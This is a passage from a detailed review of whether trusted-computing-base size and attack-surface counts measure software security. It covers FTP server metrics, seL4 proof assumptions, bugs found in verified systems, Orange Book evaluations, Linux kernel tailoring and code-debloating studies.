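| ordinary user | no account | 3/1 | 0 | 55 |
| **Weighted sum** | | | **322.00** | **392.33** |

The published sum for ProFTPD is 312.99, but the published counts and weights give 322.00. The error doesn't affect the ranking. Half of Wu-FTPD's total comes from the 39 entry and exit points that run as root and that anyone can reach.

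Each server opens one channel of the same kind, so both score 1.00 there. The data items are all files, which have a damage potential of 1, divided by the effort of getting access. The researchers counted each file twice, once for reading and once for writing:

- ProFTPD: 12 × 1/5 + 18 × 1/4 + 12 × 1/1 = 18.90
- Wu-FTPD: 23 × 1/5 + 12 × 1/3 + 9 × 1/1 = 17.60

The published results for methods, channels and data are (312.99, 1.00, 18.90) for ProFTPD and (392.33, 1.00, 17.60) for Wu-FTPD. ProFTPD is lower on methods, Wu-FTPD is lower on data, and they tie on channels. Manadhata and colleagues recommend ProFTPD to an administrator who worries about attackers gaining control of the machine, and Wu-FTPD to one who worries about the safety of the files.

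Even the ranking of the two servers on methods depends on the weights. Manadhata, Tan and colleagues (2007), in *An Approach to Measuring A System's Attack Surface*, recalculated it with different gaps between neighbouring privilege levels. Wu-FTPD always has the larger surface with a gap of 1 or 2, but ProFTPD does with a gap of 15 or more. For example, with a gap of 17 for privilege and 6 for access rights, ProFTPD scores 1,785.3 and Wu-FTPD 1,672.1. These values treat control of root as about twelve times as damaging as control of an ordinary account, which is a reasonable view. With privilege gaps between 2 and 15, the result depends on the values for access rights. Manadhata and colleagues advise analysts to choose a gap from this middle range, but their own published comparison used a gap of 1.

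The choice of weights matters less when the counts are far apart. In a comparison of two mail servers, Courier had 229 entry and exit points and Cyrus had 147, and Courier scored higher with almost any weights.

### How the researchers tested the metric

Manadhata and colleagues surveyed 20 experienced Linux administrators by email. Ninety-five percent agreed that methods and channels were the right things to measure, and 85 percent agreed about data. Seventy percent agreed that the ratio of damage potential to effort indicates how likely attackers are to use an opening. Ninety percent supported using a method's privilege to judge damage, and 70 to 85 percent, depending on the kind of opening, supported using access rights to judge effort. But only 45 percent agreed that a channel's protocol indicates how much damage it can do, and the same share agreed about a data item's type. Those who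 disagreed thought that the damage depends on the method that handles the data, whatever route the data took. The survey shows that most of the method seems sensible to the people who might use it, but it cannot show that the resulting scores are right.

The researchers also analysed 110 Microsoft security bulletins from January 2004 to February 2006. These gave 202 observations, because one bulletin can cover several flaws and Windows versions. All 202 mentioned a method, 170 a channel and 108 a data item. The researchers used a statistical model to test whether the properties used in the weights predicted Microsoft's severity rating for each flaw. Ratings tended to be higher for flaws in methods with higher privilege and lower for flaws that required more access rights, in line with the metric's assumptions.

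However, Microsoft bases its ratings on how much harm a flaw can do and how hard it is to exploit, so the test largely compares one expert judgement of damage and effort with another. Every observation was also a known vulnerability, and without data on openings that had no known flaw, the researchers could not tell whether heavily weighted openings are the ones attackers use.

Manadhata and Wing also tested their scores against patches. A patch that fixes a vulnerability lowers a system's risk, so it should also lower the system's score. They report that a majority of the patches they examined for open-source programs, including Firefox and ProFTPD, lowered the score, though their 2011 summary doesn't give the number of patches. This suggests that programmers often repair a flaw by removing or restricting an opening. The test compares each program with its own earlier version, so it doesn't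 show that a program with a low score is safer than a different program with a high one.

They came closest to checking an actual ranking when they counted vulnerability reports for the two FTP servers. Wu-FTPD, which had the larger attack surface when measured by methods, had more reports in all three databases: 1 against 0, 4 against 2, and 7 against 3. These counts are small and cover only one pair of programs, and the databases may well list some of the same flaws. Howard and colleagues had also considered this kind of count a poor measure of security. In 2007, Manadhata and colleagues acknowledged that they had validated the steps of the method but not particular measurements, and they planned to compare scores with real attacks.

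There is better evidence that closing a particular opening can stop a particular attack. In 2004 the Sasser worm spread through a flaw in a Windows service that anyone could contact on Windows 2000 and Windows XP. Microsoft had already restricted that service to local administrators on Windows Server 2003, as part of a general effort to reduce attack surface, so the worm did not affect that system. Microsoft's developers did not need to know about the flaw to prevent the attack. This supports closing openings, but it doesn't show that adding them up gives a reliable score.

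Exposure also seems to indicate where flaws are. *Approximating Attack Surfaces with Stack Traces* (2015) describes a trial on Windows 8 that used crash records to estimate which parts of the system lie on the attack surface. The estimate included 48.4 percent of the program files, and these contained 94.6 percent of the known vulnerabilities. Part of the pattern may arise because people find more flaws in code they can easily reach, but attackers have the same reason to look there.

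### What each count leaves out

Attack surface depends little on the code behind an opening. A method that passes its input to a hundred lines of simple code can have the same weight as one that passes it to a hundred thousand lines of complicated code, especially if, as with the FTP servers, the analyst counts only direct entry points. The size of the trusted base reflects that difference. The trusted base also includes parts that can do harm without receiving data from an outsider, such as a faulty compiler or a dishonest Xen administrator. Manadhata and colleagues also exclude side-channel attacks, in which the attacker infers secrets from evidence such as how long a computation takes.

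TCB size does not reflect settings. The Windows NT checklists cut Howard's score by a third without removing a line from the kernel, and Microsoft's restriction on the service that Sasser attacked did not reduce the amount of trusted code. TCB size also treats a component that anyone on the internet can contact the same as an equally large one that accepts requests only from a single local program. Kurmus and others later combined the two ideas for operating-system kernels by counting the lines of code that an attacker can reach.

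The two counts can also favour different designs, as they did for Xen's domain builder. Murray and colleagues accepted more trusted code there in return for a single entry point. Neither count was enough to choose between the designs, because the choice depended on how hard it would be to check incoming requests.

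## The case that size and counts measure the wrong thing

Neither count was enough to choose between designs for Xen's domain builder, and some critics think the same problem arises elsewhere. They argue that code size is a poor proxy for correctness, that whoever does the counting can change the boundary of what gets counted, and that systems fail because of assumptions nobody wrote down. A few doubt that any number could measure security. Supporters of small trusted bases can answer each objection, but in some of their answers they concede a good deal to the critics.

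### Code that cannot do harm

*Why I Stopped Caring About the TCB* (Ghosn and Kogias, 2025) attacks the use of code size as a measure in confidential computing, where a customer runs a program on someone else's computer without trusting its owner. The processor provides a trusted execution environment (TEE), a protected area that the machine's operating system and hypervisor cannot read or alter. With Intel's SGX, which made TEEs popular, developers put only the security-critical part of an application inside the TEE. The TCB then consists of the hardware, the code in the TEE and the tools that compile and package that code. Developers hoped that they and outside auditors could examine so little code completely.

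Ghosn and Kogias argue that, in practice, the code inside a TEE can rarely be verified or audited. Reviewing recent research, they found no project that had verified all of it. Researchers usually proved only particular properties, which leaves room for unexpected behaviour. Auditing is no easier, because any useful program relies on external libraries, which rely on further libraries, and all of them keep changing. Many customers have also moved to confidential virtual machines, which are TEEs that hold a complete operating system and run existing software unmodified. Ghosn and Kogias doubt that the small TCB was ever purely a security choice, because the first version of SGX had only 94 MB of protected memory and larger programs ran slowly.

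Ghosn and Kogias mainly argue that the goal is to stop data from leaking, and that a small TCB is only a means to it. The hardware already shields the inside of a TEE from direct interference, so an attack has to come through the TEE's interactions with untrusted code. These include requests to the operating system or hypervisor, virtual disks and network cards, interrupts, and shared memory. They conclude that developers should concentrate on these interfaces and on what information crosses them.

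Their example is a family of attacks called Ahoi, in which a malicious host sends the TEE misleading notifications, such as interrupts. The attacks worked against confidential virtual machines running a full operating system, and also against small software layers for SGX whose developers had tried to keep the TCB small. These developers had removed a lot of code but kept the vulnerable interface. Their layers still had to support existing programs such as the web server NGINX, so they had rewritten parts of an operating system in simplified form, including interrupt handling, without always considering how someone might attack those parts.

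Ghosn and Kogias therefore want developers to guarantee what code cannot do, instead of trying to understand everything it does. For example, they argue that an AI system's vector arithmetic library poses no security risk, however large it is, if it cannot communicate with the rest of the system.

They propose dividing the software in a TEE into modules that the hardware keeps apart. An ordinary module could be of any size, but it would have no direct access to the network or storage and could not handle interrupts or make arbitrary requests to the hypervisor. They describe two designs:

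- **A trusted intermediary.** One privileged component controls all communication between modules, and between modules and the outside. Existing AMD processors support this design.
- **Several trusted modules.** One module handles the network and another handles storage. The system lets each ordinary module use only the channels it needs. In an extreme version, a whole server communicates only through a trusted network card that encrypts and filters its traffic.

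Both designs need hardware that can isolate modules and has at least two levels of privilege. They also need attestation (evidence from the hardware about what is running) that covers the modules and the channels between them. A customer could then check which flows of information the system permits. The designs are untested proposals from a short position paper.

A minimizer can reply that the first design is very close to Anderson's reference monitor and, as Ghosn and Kogias acknowledge, still depends on the correctness of "a single small privileged piece of code". The second design spreads the trust over several components, but it still needs the network and storage modules to work, along with the mechanism that confines everything else. By Wagner's test, a module that cannot violate the security goal is already outside the TCB. Ghosn and Kogias have therefore described a way to shrink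 the TCB, and their objection is really to counting everything inside a TEE as part of it.

The vector library example also depends on the goal. An isolated library cannot leak data, but it can still return wrong answers. If the security policy requires correct results, the library is still trusted and the number of flaws in it matters.

The Ahoi attacks refute the idea that a small amount of code is a defence in itself. Anderson wanted the monitor to be small so that people could examine it, and the developers of the SGX layers had apparently not examined this interface well enough. But an attack that works on both large and small systems doesn't show that the two are equally safe, because the larger ones may have many other flaws that the smaller ones lack.

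### Who draws the boundary

Wagner's test gives a definite boundary only after someone has chosen the security goal and how people will use the system. The history of government evaluation shows how much can depend on these choices.

Marvin Schaefer, chief scientist at the US government centre that produced the Orange Book, writes in *If A1 is the Answer, What was the Question?* that designers in the 1970s wanted to put everything relevant to security into a small kernel, but some programs did not fit. For example, a scheduler divides processor time among users with different clearances, so it works best if it has information about all of them. A malicious program could then use the scheduler's decisions to signal secrets to a user without clearance, even if the scheduler did exactly what its specification required. Partly because of such programs, the field began calling systems "trusted"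 instead of "secure" and replaced the term "security kernel" with "trusted computing base". Schaefer calls the new term vaguely defined and thinks its adoption led people to abandon Anderson's requirement of simplicity.

At class C2, the TCB had to control only "a defined subset" of the programs and data in the system. Evaluators then had to decide what should happen when a program outside the subset tried to use a file inside it, and whether the TCB should record what outside programs did. Such questions could hold up an evaluation for months. The people who wrote the Orange Book often disagreed about what a term meant when evaluators asked them.

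Lipner (2015), in *The Birth and Death of the Orange Book*, reports similar disputes between evaluators and the companies whose products they judged. They argued about whether the channels between programs needed access controls, and how far the controls should apply to operators in the machine room, who could touch the hardware. A 1988 entry in their online forum defined "security relevant" as "anything which the evaluation community feels may be relevant to system security".

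The choice of boundary could decide a product's grade. An early draft of the Orange Book listed the hypervisor KVM/370 as a candidate for A1, the top class. Its kernel kept virtual machines apart, but when several people shared one virtual machine, it could not control which of them opened which file. According to Schaefer, the product would have received a D, the lowest grade, despite its design. The evaluators wanted to insist that each virtual machine have only one user. Such a rule excludes a whole class of problems from the evaluation without changing any code or fixing any flaw.

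A grade also applied to only one version of a product, and evaluations took so long that this version was often several maintenance releases behind the one on sale. The Common Criteria, the international scheme that replaced the Orange Book, let people choose requirements more freely through documents called protection profiles. Schaefer objects that this can produce many slightly different sets of requirements that even sophisticated customers will struggle to compare.

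In the late 1990s, independent researchers began to demonstrate flaws in commercial products, and Lipner writes that evaluated products "fared no better under attack than any others". In 2014, the US body responsible for Common Criteria evaluations announced that broad evaluation of operating systems did not improve security enough to justify its cost, and that it would test only specific features from then on. Lipner, who had reviewed the Orange Book before publication, concludes that its disadvantages seem to outweigh its benefits.

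This record is much weaker evidence against small TCBs than it first appears. Lipner's table of evaluations from 1984 to 1998 has 76 entries, including repeat evaluations of the same product:

| Class | Completed evaluations |
|---|---|
| C1 | 1 |
| C2 | 32 |
| B1 | 28 |
| B2 | 6 |
| B3 | 5 |
| A1 | 4 |

Only classes B3 and A1 required developers to minimize the TCB, and 67 of the 76 evaluations were in lower classes. The poor performance of evaluated products therefore shows mainly that a certificate for a large operating system is a bad guide to its security. Few customers wanted products in the higher classes. Digital Equipment cancelled its high-security system in 1990 for lack of a market, and users found the strict controls on classified data confusing. The government never ran a large trial of small TCBs, so advocates of minimization cannot claim the period as a success either.

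A machine-checked proof leaves less room to move the boundary. According to *Which code is verified?*, a discussion on the seL4 forum, every piece of C code in the kernel's source file has a proof, is covered by an explicit assumption, or never runs as part of the kernel. If anything is missing, the proof fails. A developer therefore can't quietly leave out an awkward function the way a company could define an awkward file out of its C2 subset.

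However, people still choose the configuration, and the seL4 proofs apply only to particular processor types and settings. As of March 2026, according to Heiser, they did not cover the version of seL4 that limits how much processor time each task can use, which many real-time systems need. Someone who switches to that version runs a kernel of about the same size with much weaker evidence that it is correct.

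Schaefer's preferred remedy is a few fixed classes for everyone. He still thinks this was the right decision, because procurement officers needed grades they could compare. For TCB size, someone other than the developer would have to set the security goal, the configuration and the boundary before the count begins.

### What nobody listed

*Uncovering Assumptions in Information Security* (Bishop and Armstrong, 2005) points out that if a security assumption is wrong, the system has vulnerabilities that its owners don't know about and so cannot guard against. A count of known components or assumptions will not include such a mistake. The best evidence on this problem comes from formally verified software, because developers must write down much of what they take for granted in order to prove the software correct.

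The seL4 developers publish a list in *What the Proofs Assume*. It has seven entries:

- **Assembly code.** The kernel contains about 340 lines of hand-written assembly on ARM processors, and a similar amount on others. The developers assume that these lines are correct.
- **Hardware.** The processor works as the formal model predicts, and nobody has tampered with it.
- **Hardware management.** The assembly code correctly manages the processor's caches, which hold temporary copies of data, and these operations do not otherwise affect the kernel's behaviour.
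- **Boot code.** About 1,200 lines correctly load the kernel and set up its first state.
- **Virtual memory.** The developers have found all the conditions under which the kernel's own use of memory behaves normally. They prove that the kernel meets these conditions, but the proof checker cannot tell them whether they have left one out.
- **Direct memory access.** Devices that can write to memory without going through the processor are absent or behave properly.
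- **Side channels.** The hardware model includes every route by which information could leak. Only the proof of confidentiality needs this assumption.

The developers know that the last assumption is false, because the model leaves out timing. The proof remains valid, but its conclusion applies only to the channels in the model. Software can also cause hardware to fail. Heiser notes that the proof does not cover Rowhammer, in which a program disturbs memory by accessing it very intensively.

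The list also shows how counting assumptions can mislead. In 2010 Heiser and his fellow developers gave four: the compiler, the assembly code, the hardware and the boot code. They have since removed the compiler on processors for which they can verify its output, but the current list is longer because it describes some of the remaining assumptions in more detail. The developers also assume that the underlying logic is consistent and that the proof checker checked this proof correctly, but they consider these two different in kind and leave them off the list. The count has therefore risen from four to seven, or nine with those two, even though the proof now covers more. Comparing only the counts would wrongly suggest that seL4 had become less secure.

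Other researchers have looked for flaws in verified software directly. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011), in *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, tested compilers with Csmith, a tool that writes random C programs. They compiled each program with several compilers, ran the results and compared the outputs. If one compiler's output differed from the rest, that compiler was probably wrong. This works only if each program has one correct meaning, so Csmith had to avoid 191 kinds of code whose behaviour the C standard leaves undefined, as well as any dependence on 52 other choices that the standard leaves to the compiler.

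Over three years, Yang and colleagues reported more than 325 previously unknown compiler bugs. Every compiler they tested, including CompCert, crashed on some valid programs and silently mistranslated others. CompCert's developers had proved much of it correct, and its bugs were in the parts without a proof. Yang and colleagues note that parsers, libraries and the code for reading and writing files usually remain in the TCB of verified software.

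The researchers found no bugs in CompCert's proved middle stages, which optimize a program before the compiler turns it into machine code. All the other compilers had bugs in these stages. By early 2011, the version of CompCert then under development was the only compiler in which Csmith could find no mistranslations, after about six years of processor time spent testing it.

Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, examined three research prototypes called IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. Each keeps copies of data on several servers and uses a protocol to make the copies agree even when servers crash or messages arrive late. The researchers read the code and specifications, injected network and disk faults, and checked whether a bug in one system also occurred in the others. They found 16 bugs:

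| Where the bug lay | Verdi | Chapar | IronFleet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verified protocol | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Shim layer | 8 | 3 | 0 |
| Specification | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Verification tools | 0 | 0 | 3 |

The shim layer is the unverified code that connects the proved part to the operating system and the network. Two of Verdi's eight bugs were in communication with clients. One crashed the server if a client's request arrived in more than one piece. The other let a client hide a second command inside the first, because the server didn't separate requests properly. Another three bugs were in the code that restores a server after a crash, and the last three could crash a server when another server fell behind.

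Chapar's three shim bugs were all in communication between servers. Two arose because its algorithms required a reliable network, but the code sent data in a way that could lose or repeat messages. A repeated message could overwrite newer data with older data. The third bug let certain client input hang the system and corrupt its storage.

One of the two specification bugs was in IronFleet, whose specification did not require each request to take effect exactly once, so the software could have passed verification without that protection. Its developers replied that they had never intended to guarantee this, and they added a comment to make that clear. The other bug was in Chapar, where a test in an example client program checked the wrong variable and so could never fail.

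IronFleet's three tool bugs are the most worrying because they undermined the checking itself. The package came with incompatible libraries that made the automatic prover crash. The build manager did not detect the crash and reported success, so it would accept any program, even an obviously wrong one. Another tool reported that it had found no errors if a user interrupted verification.

The parts in which Fonseca and colleagues found bugs typically had only a few hundred lines, a tiny fraction of a TCB that also contained an operating system and a verifier. Line counts would therefore have been a poor guide to where these bugs were. But they excluded bugs in the operating system, the hardware and the core of the verifier, so they cannot show that the larger components had fewer. They also warn against generalizing from three prototypes.

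Both studies partly support the minimizers. Fonseca and colleagues searched for more than eight months and found no bugs in the verified protocols. In one year of bug reports for four widely used unverified systems, they counted 12 protocol bugs, with at least one in each system. They do not treat this as a direct comparison, because the unverified systems were larger and had more features and many more users. Still, protocols of this kind are notoriously hard to get right, and the proofs seem to have kept bugs out of them.

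The seL4 developers reply that assumptions "are not limitations or problems". With an exhaustive list, reviewers can examine a few specific items instead of many thousands of lines of code. Fonseca and colleagues applied this idea by building tests for the boundary between verified and unverified code. The tests detected 13 of the 16 bugs.

The reply is persuasive for known items, but it doesn't make the list complete. Anyone listing Verdi's TCB would have included the shim layer, so its bugs were in a listed component. But the entry "the shim layer is correct" left out a more specific assumption, that a request always arrives in one piece, which was false. A list can therefore name every component and still miss an assumption, which is a reason to write assumptions out in detail even though this raises the count.

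### Whether any number could measure security

Some critics object to attempts to measure security at all. Bellovin (2006), in *On the Brittleness of Software and the Infeasibility of Security Metrics*, contrasts software with physical structures. Engineers can calculate the load a bridge will bear, and laboratories rate safes by how long they resist a burglar with given tools. Software is brittle because a single mistake can make a strong defence useless. An attacker who knows of a suitable flaw needs little effort to get in, however much work went into the rest of the system.

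This is a serious objection to treating TCB size or attack surface as a measure of strength. A system with 5 flaws is not 2,600 times as strong as one with 13,000, since a single attack can defeat either. But the chance that nobody finds a usable flaw this year also matters, and it is higher when there are fewer flaws. People who argue for minimizing the TCB or attack surface need to claim only that.

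*Quantified Security is a Weak Hypothesis* (Verendel, 2009) surveyed attempts made between 1981 and 2008 to measure security. It found that it was unclear whether most methods were valid, because researchers had seldom tested them against data from systems in use. Many methods also borrowed assumptions from other fields, such as reliability theory, without good evidence that they held for security. Manadhata and Wing's attack-surface metric fits this description fairly well, since they had very little data on whether systems with low scores suffered fewer attacks.

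Researchers do not agree on what "attack surface" means. *Attack surface definitions* (Theisen et al., 2018) reviewed 644 works that used the phrase and found that 71 percent neither defined it nor cited a definition. The definitions in the rest fell into six broad groups. One published figure for attack surface may therefore count the methods that handle outside data, while another counts the flaws an attacker can reach. Researchers can avoid this problem by stating a definition and using it consistently, as Manadhata and Wing did.

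*Unfalsifiability of security claims* (Herley, 2016) argues that an attack can show that a system is insecure, but no observation can show that it is secure. It follows that new attacks can give people reasons to add safeguards, but nobody can refute the claim that a particular safeguard is necessary. If a system without the safeguard goes ten years without a break-in, a defender of the claim can always say that the right attacker has not come along yet. Herley concludes that when people justify safeguards with claims that cannot be refuted, ranking the safeguards becomes a subjective comparison of assumptions.

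"A secure system needs a small TCB" is a claim of this kind. So is "an alignment method with many unverified assumptions cannot be safe", because years of good behaviour by an AI system would not refute it. People who hold such views can avoid Herley's objection by making a weaker claim that evidence could refute. For example, a single counterexample would refute the claim that an attacker cannot make seL4 write past the end of an array, given the listed assumptions. Records of vulnerabilities and attacks could refute the claim that systems with smaller TCBs suffer fewer or less damaging break-ins.

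## Do smaller counts go with fewer or milder break-ins?

People who recommend a small trusted base or attack surface may be making any of three claims: that larger programs contain more flaws, that removing code or moving it out of the trusted part reduces the harm attackers can do, or, most ambitiously, that you can tell from a count which of two products is safer. Nearly all the evidence on these claims comes from lists of past vulnerabilities, which are much easier to get than records of break-ins.

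### Less code and fewer known flaws

Linux is convenient for testing whether less code means fewer flaws, because whoever compiles the kernel can leave parts out. Few people do this carefully. The kernel has more than 11,000 configuration options, and distributors such as Ubuntu enable almost everything because they don't know what their users will need.

*Attack Surface Metrics and Automated Compile-Time OS Kernel Tailoring*, by Kurmus, Tartler and colleagues, presents a tool that chooses the kernel's compile-time options for a particular machine. The administrator runs the machine's normal work while the kernel records which of its functions run. The tool traces these functions back to lines of source code, works out which options those lines require, and finds a small set of options that includes them all.

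To measure the result, Kurmus and colleagues defined attack surface by what an attacker can reach. They start from the kernel's call graph, a map of which functions call which others. Some functions are entry points, which the attacker can call directly. Others are barriers, such as those that check for administrator powers. The attack surface consists of every function that the attacker can reach from an entry point without passing through a barrier. The measurement adds up a score μ for each of them:

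AS = Σ μ(*f*) for all functions *f* in the attack surface

The score can be the function's line count or a standard measure of its complexity. It can also be 1 if developers changed the function to fix a CVE in the past seven years, and 0 otherwise.

Kurmus and colleagues tested two Ubuntu machines, a web server and a workstation that shared files over a network. They considered a powerful attacker, who can reach the whole running kernel and any module it might load, and a confined attacker, who controls only a sandboxed program without administrator privileges.

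| Machine and attacker | Reachable lines, standard kernel | Reachable lines, tailored kernel | Functions with a past CVE, standard | Functions with a past CVE, tailored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web server, powerful | 6,080,858 | 895,513 | 848 | 338 |
| Web server, confined | 2,403,022 | 425,361 | 485 | 203 |
| Workstation, powerful | 6,080,858 | 1,122,545 | 848 | 429 |
| Workstation, confined | 2,465,202 | 550,669 | 524 | 276 |

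Tailoring removed 78 to 85 percent of the reachable lines, but only 47 to 60 percent of the functions with a past CVE. The tailored kernels ran about as fast as the standard one and worked normally, although the researchers had to add eight options that the recording had missed.

More code therefore came with more known flaws, but not proportionally more. Against the powerful attacker, the web server's standard kernel had about 14 functions with a past CVE per 100,000 lines. Tailoring removed code that had 10 per 100,000 lines and kept code that had 38.

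Kurmus and colleagues suspect that the records are biased, because people use, test and audit popular code more and so find more of its flaws. Earlier studies had also found more bugs in drivers than in other parts of the kernel. If the records are biased in this way, tailoring removed a larger share of the real flaws than of the known ones. Alternatively, the code every server needs may actually have more flaws per line. Kurmus and colleagues write that functions in the tailored kernel had fewer CVEs on average than those left out, but their own table suggests the opposite, since about 1 percent of the functions in the web server's tailored kernel had a past CVE, compared with 0.3 percent of those removed.

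Exposure may be a better guide than size to where the known flaws are. In the Windows 8 trial that used crash records, files on the estimated attack surface averaged about 19 times as many known vulnerabilities as files off it, though the same bias could account for part of the difference.

AI-assisted bug hunting could reduce the bias, because a model can search rarely used code as thoroughly as popular code. Mozilla's search of Firefox with Mythos found many flaws, but results for one large program can't show whether small ones do better. To test that, researchers would have to run the same model with the same budget per line on a large kernel and on small, heavily reviewed code, and report all searches, including those that found nothing.

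Advocates of minimizing trusted code expect about five serious bugs in 10,000 lines even at the optimistic flaw density, so finding a few in the small code would not count against their view. It would be more worrying if the small code had as many flaws per line as the large kernel. It would still have far fewer in total, but years of careful review would seem to have achieved little. The test is stricter for seL4, because a single counterexample would refute its proof.

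### Moving code out of the trusted part

In their microkernel study, Biggs and colleagues examined how much harm an attacker could have done with known Linux flaws if the operating system had been structured differently. They took all 115 Linux CVEs rated critical as of late 2017, meaning they scored at least 9 out of 10 on the standard severity scale, which reflects how easy a flaw is to exploit and how much damage it can do.

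For each flaw, the researchers imagined the same attack on an seL4-based operating system with all of Linux's functions, then judged the worst it could do to their imaginary security-critical application. Two of the three researchers rated each flaw independently, and the third settled disagreements. Three of the CVEs had too little information to rate.

| Effect on the application | Flaws | Share of 112 |
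|---|---|---|
| None, with any well-designed microkernel system | 33 | 29% |
| None, but only if the microkernel is verified | 12 | 11% |
| Loss of a service, such as networking | 19 | 17% |
| Attacker could still read or alter data | 43 | 38% |
| As serious as on Linux | 5 | 4% |

One flaw in the second row affected Google's Nexus phones. Linux mishandled certain pages of memory, which let a malicious app gain the kernel's powers. Even a microkernel has to manage memory pages, so an unverified one could contain the same mistake. The last row contains a flaw in a phone's touchscreen driver. The driver needed access to a connection that an attacker could also use to rewrite the phone's firmware, and so take control before any kernel had started.

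Biggs and colleagues conclude that 96 percent of the flaws would no longer be critical. That figure includes the 43 that would still let an attacker read or alter the application's data. Heiser explains on his blog that most of these gave the attacker control of the graphics processor, and therefore of what appears on the screen (*Microkernels Really Do Improve Security*, microkerneldude, 2018). The attacker would no longer control the whole machine, but could trick the user into typing a password into a fake window. A more cautious summary is that 57 percent of the flaws would not affect the application or would only deny it a service.

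The study relies on judgement, since nobody built the operating system or ran the attacks. Biggs and colleagues assumed that the separation between services would work as intended, and that the application would protect itself by, for example, encrypting its files. They acknowledge that most existing applications don't protect themselves this way. They also didn't count new flaws the redesign might introduce, such as giving a service more access than it needs. When a reader of the blog raised this possibility, Heiser answered that he didn't see how a better structure could allow new kinds of attack, though builders might find it harder than expected to keep the parts separate.

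The ratings are somewhat uncertain. Biggs and colleagues don't report how often the two raters agreed. They discuss one file-system flaw in detail and conclude that it threatens only availability, because the application could have encrypted its files, but their table also lists the flaw as a threat to confidentiality and integrity. Another reader asked Heiser why the study counted one USB flaw as eliminated and another as still dangerous. He replied that the details were difficult to reconstruct after more than five years.

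Biggs and colleagues put the statistical uncertainty at about nine percentage points, but the real uncertainty is probably larger. Their figure is roughly right if the 112 flaws are unrelated, but 74 of the original 115 have identifiers from 2016 or 2017. Twelve of the 43 that still threaten data have almost consecutive identifiers and identical ratings, so they may well be similar flaws that someone reported together.

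The researchers also had a stake in the answer. Heiser, who did the study with two undergraduate students, had worked on microkernels for about 25 years. In his post he calls using Linux in security- or safety-critical systems "professional malpractice", a much stronger claim than the ratings can support.

Still, the main result could hold despite a good deal of error. Even if half of the 45 flaws counted as eliminated were still critical, about three quarters of the 112 would have dropped below that level. Flaws become less severe because a faulty driver, for example, doesn't have the kernel's powers when it runs outside the kernel, and this is easy to check in individual cases.

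The benefit comes mostly from separation rather than from having less code. The imaginary system does everything Linux does and is assumed to contain the same flaws, except where a proof excludes them. Most of the flaws are just in places where they can do less damage. The benefit depends on the kernel being small enough to verify only for the 12 flaws in the second row. Separation is still only as reliable as the kernel that enforces it, which is a good reason to keep that kernel small. But the study doesn't support removing code from a program without limiting what the remaining code can do.

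### Cutting code out of a program

Linux's configuration options tell the compiler which code belongs to which feature. Many programs have nothing comparable, so researchers have built tools to find and remove code a user doesn't need, which they call debloating. Experiments with these tools show that a program can shrink a lot without becoming much harder to attack.

Modern systems usually stop attackers from running their own code inside a program, but an attacker who has found a flaw can reuse code that is already there. The attacker chains together gadgets, short sequences of instructions that each end in a jump or return the attacker can redirect to the next one. Developers of debloating tools have often cited a drop in the number of gadgets as evidence of better security.

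In *Is Less Really More?*, Brown and Pande (2019) tested this by using two tools, CARVE and CHISEL, to make 21 reduced versions of 13 programs and libraries. The number of gadgets fell in every version, by 2 to 84 percent. But 33 to 72 percent of the ordinary gadgets in the reduced versions were new.

New gadgets appear because removing code changes how the compiler arranges the rest. On common Intel and AMD processors, instructions also vary in length, so an attacker can jump into the middle of one and run a different instruction. A small change to the program can therefore create many new gadgets.

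An attacker doesn't need many gadgets, only one for each kind of operation the attack requires, such as adding two numbers or loading a value. Brown and Pande checked each version against three lists of operations:

- 11 kinds needed for a practical attack;
- 35 kinds needed for a practical attack that also works when the system randomizes memory addresses;
- 17 kinds needed to carry out any computation.

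In 15 of the 21 debloated versions, the gadgets covered fewer operations than in the original program on at least one list and no more on the others. In two, coverage did not change. In the remaining four, the gadgets covered more operations on at least one list, so debloating had given the attacker new abilities.

Debloating did have one consistent benefit. It changed or moved almost every gadget, so an attack of this kind written for the original program would probably fail on the reduced one. This protection comes from the program being different, not from it being smaller.

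Brown and Pande measured only gadgets, the materials for one family of attacks. An attacker also needs a flaw to get started, and debloating may have removed some flaws. Their results show that a falling gadget count is unreliable evidence of security, but not that debloating is useless.

Later evaluations found the more basic problem that reduced programs often don't work. *A Broad Comparative Evaluation of Software Debloating Tools* (Brown, Meily and colleagues, 2023) tested ten tools on 20 programs. On the more complex programs, only 22 percent of attempts produced a passable result. Comparing the behaviour of reduced and original programs on automatically generated inputs showed that only 13 percent of all attempts had produced a correct and robust program. Security, measured by the kinds and quality of gadgets available, typically didn't improve significantly. Two of the tools were the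 researchers' own, and one of these failed on every program.

Brown and colleagues chose not to count how many past CVEs each debloating tool removed. They argue that patching a known flaw is usually easier and safer than debloating. Debloating removes an unknown flaw only if it happens to be in code the user doesn't need, and nobody will know whether the flaw was removed.

This is a good argument against using past CVEs to compare tools, but a weaker one against removing code. Kurmus and colleagues describe a flaw in RDS, a rarely used Linux network protocol. Someone published an attack in 2010 that let an ordinary user take over the machine. The tailored workstation kernel didn't contain RDS, so its owner would have been safe from this attack even before anyone knew about the flaw.

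Bilal, Zaffar and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Code Debloating with Ground Truth-based Evaluation*, examined more closely what the tools remove. They chose a task for each of 11 programs and cut each program by hand to the code its task required, including error handling. Two researchers did this independently and agreed almost completely. The web server nginx, for example, shrank from 80,357 lines to 34,956 when its only task was to serve static files.

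They then compared these versions with the output of eight tools. The table gives averages for seven of them, because the eighth, RAZOR, works on compiled programs, which the researchers couldn't compare line by line.

| Tool | Unit | Needed code removed | Unneeded code kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blade | lines | 71% | 9% |
| Chisel | lines | 73% | 10% |
| Cov | lines | 55% | 24% |
| Cov-A | lines | 29% | 57% |
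| LMCAS | functions | 5% | 85% |
| TRIMMER | functions | 6% | 66% |
| OCCAM | functions | 0% | 80% |

Blade, Chisel and Cov run the program on test cases and remove code that the tests don't seem to need. Cov-A adds some analysis of the code to keep more of it. LMCAS, TRIMMER and OCCAM analyse the code without relying on tests, and remove only what they can tell is unnecessary.

Code for handling rare problems seldom runs in tests, so the test-based tools tend to remove it. Chisel removed checks from rm, the Unix program that deletes files, and rm could then keep deleting when its record of the directory was invalid. Blade removed a different safeguard from rm, and the reduced program deleted the test machine's directory of system programs during testing. Blade also removed a sorting program's locks, which prevent two threads from changing the same queue at once. Cov-A was supposed to reduce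 gzip to a program that could only decompress files, but it left in part of the compression code. If someone tried to compress a file with this version, it could delete the original without producing a compressed copy.

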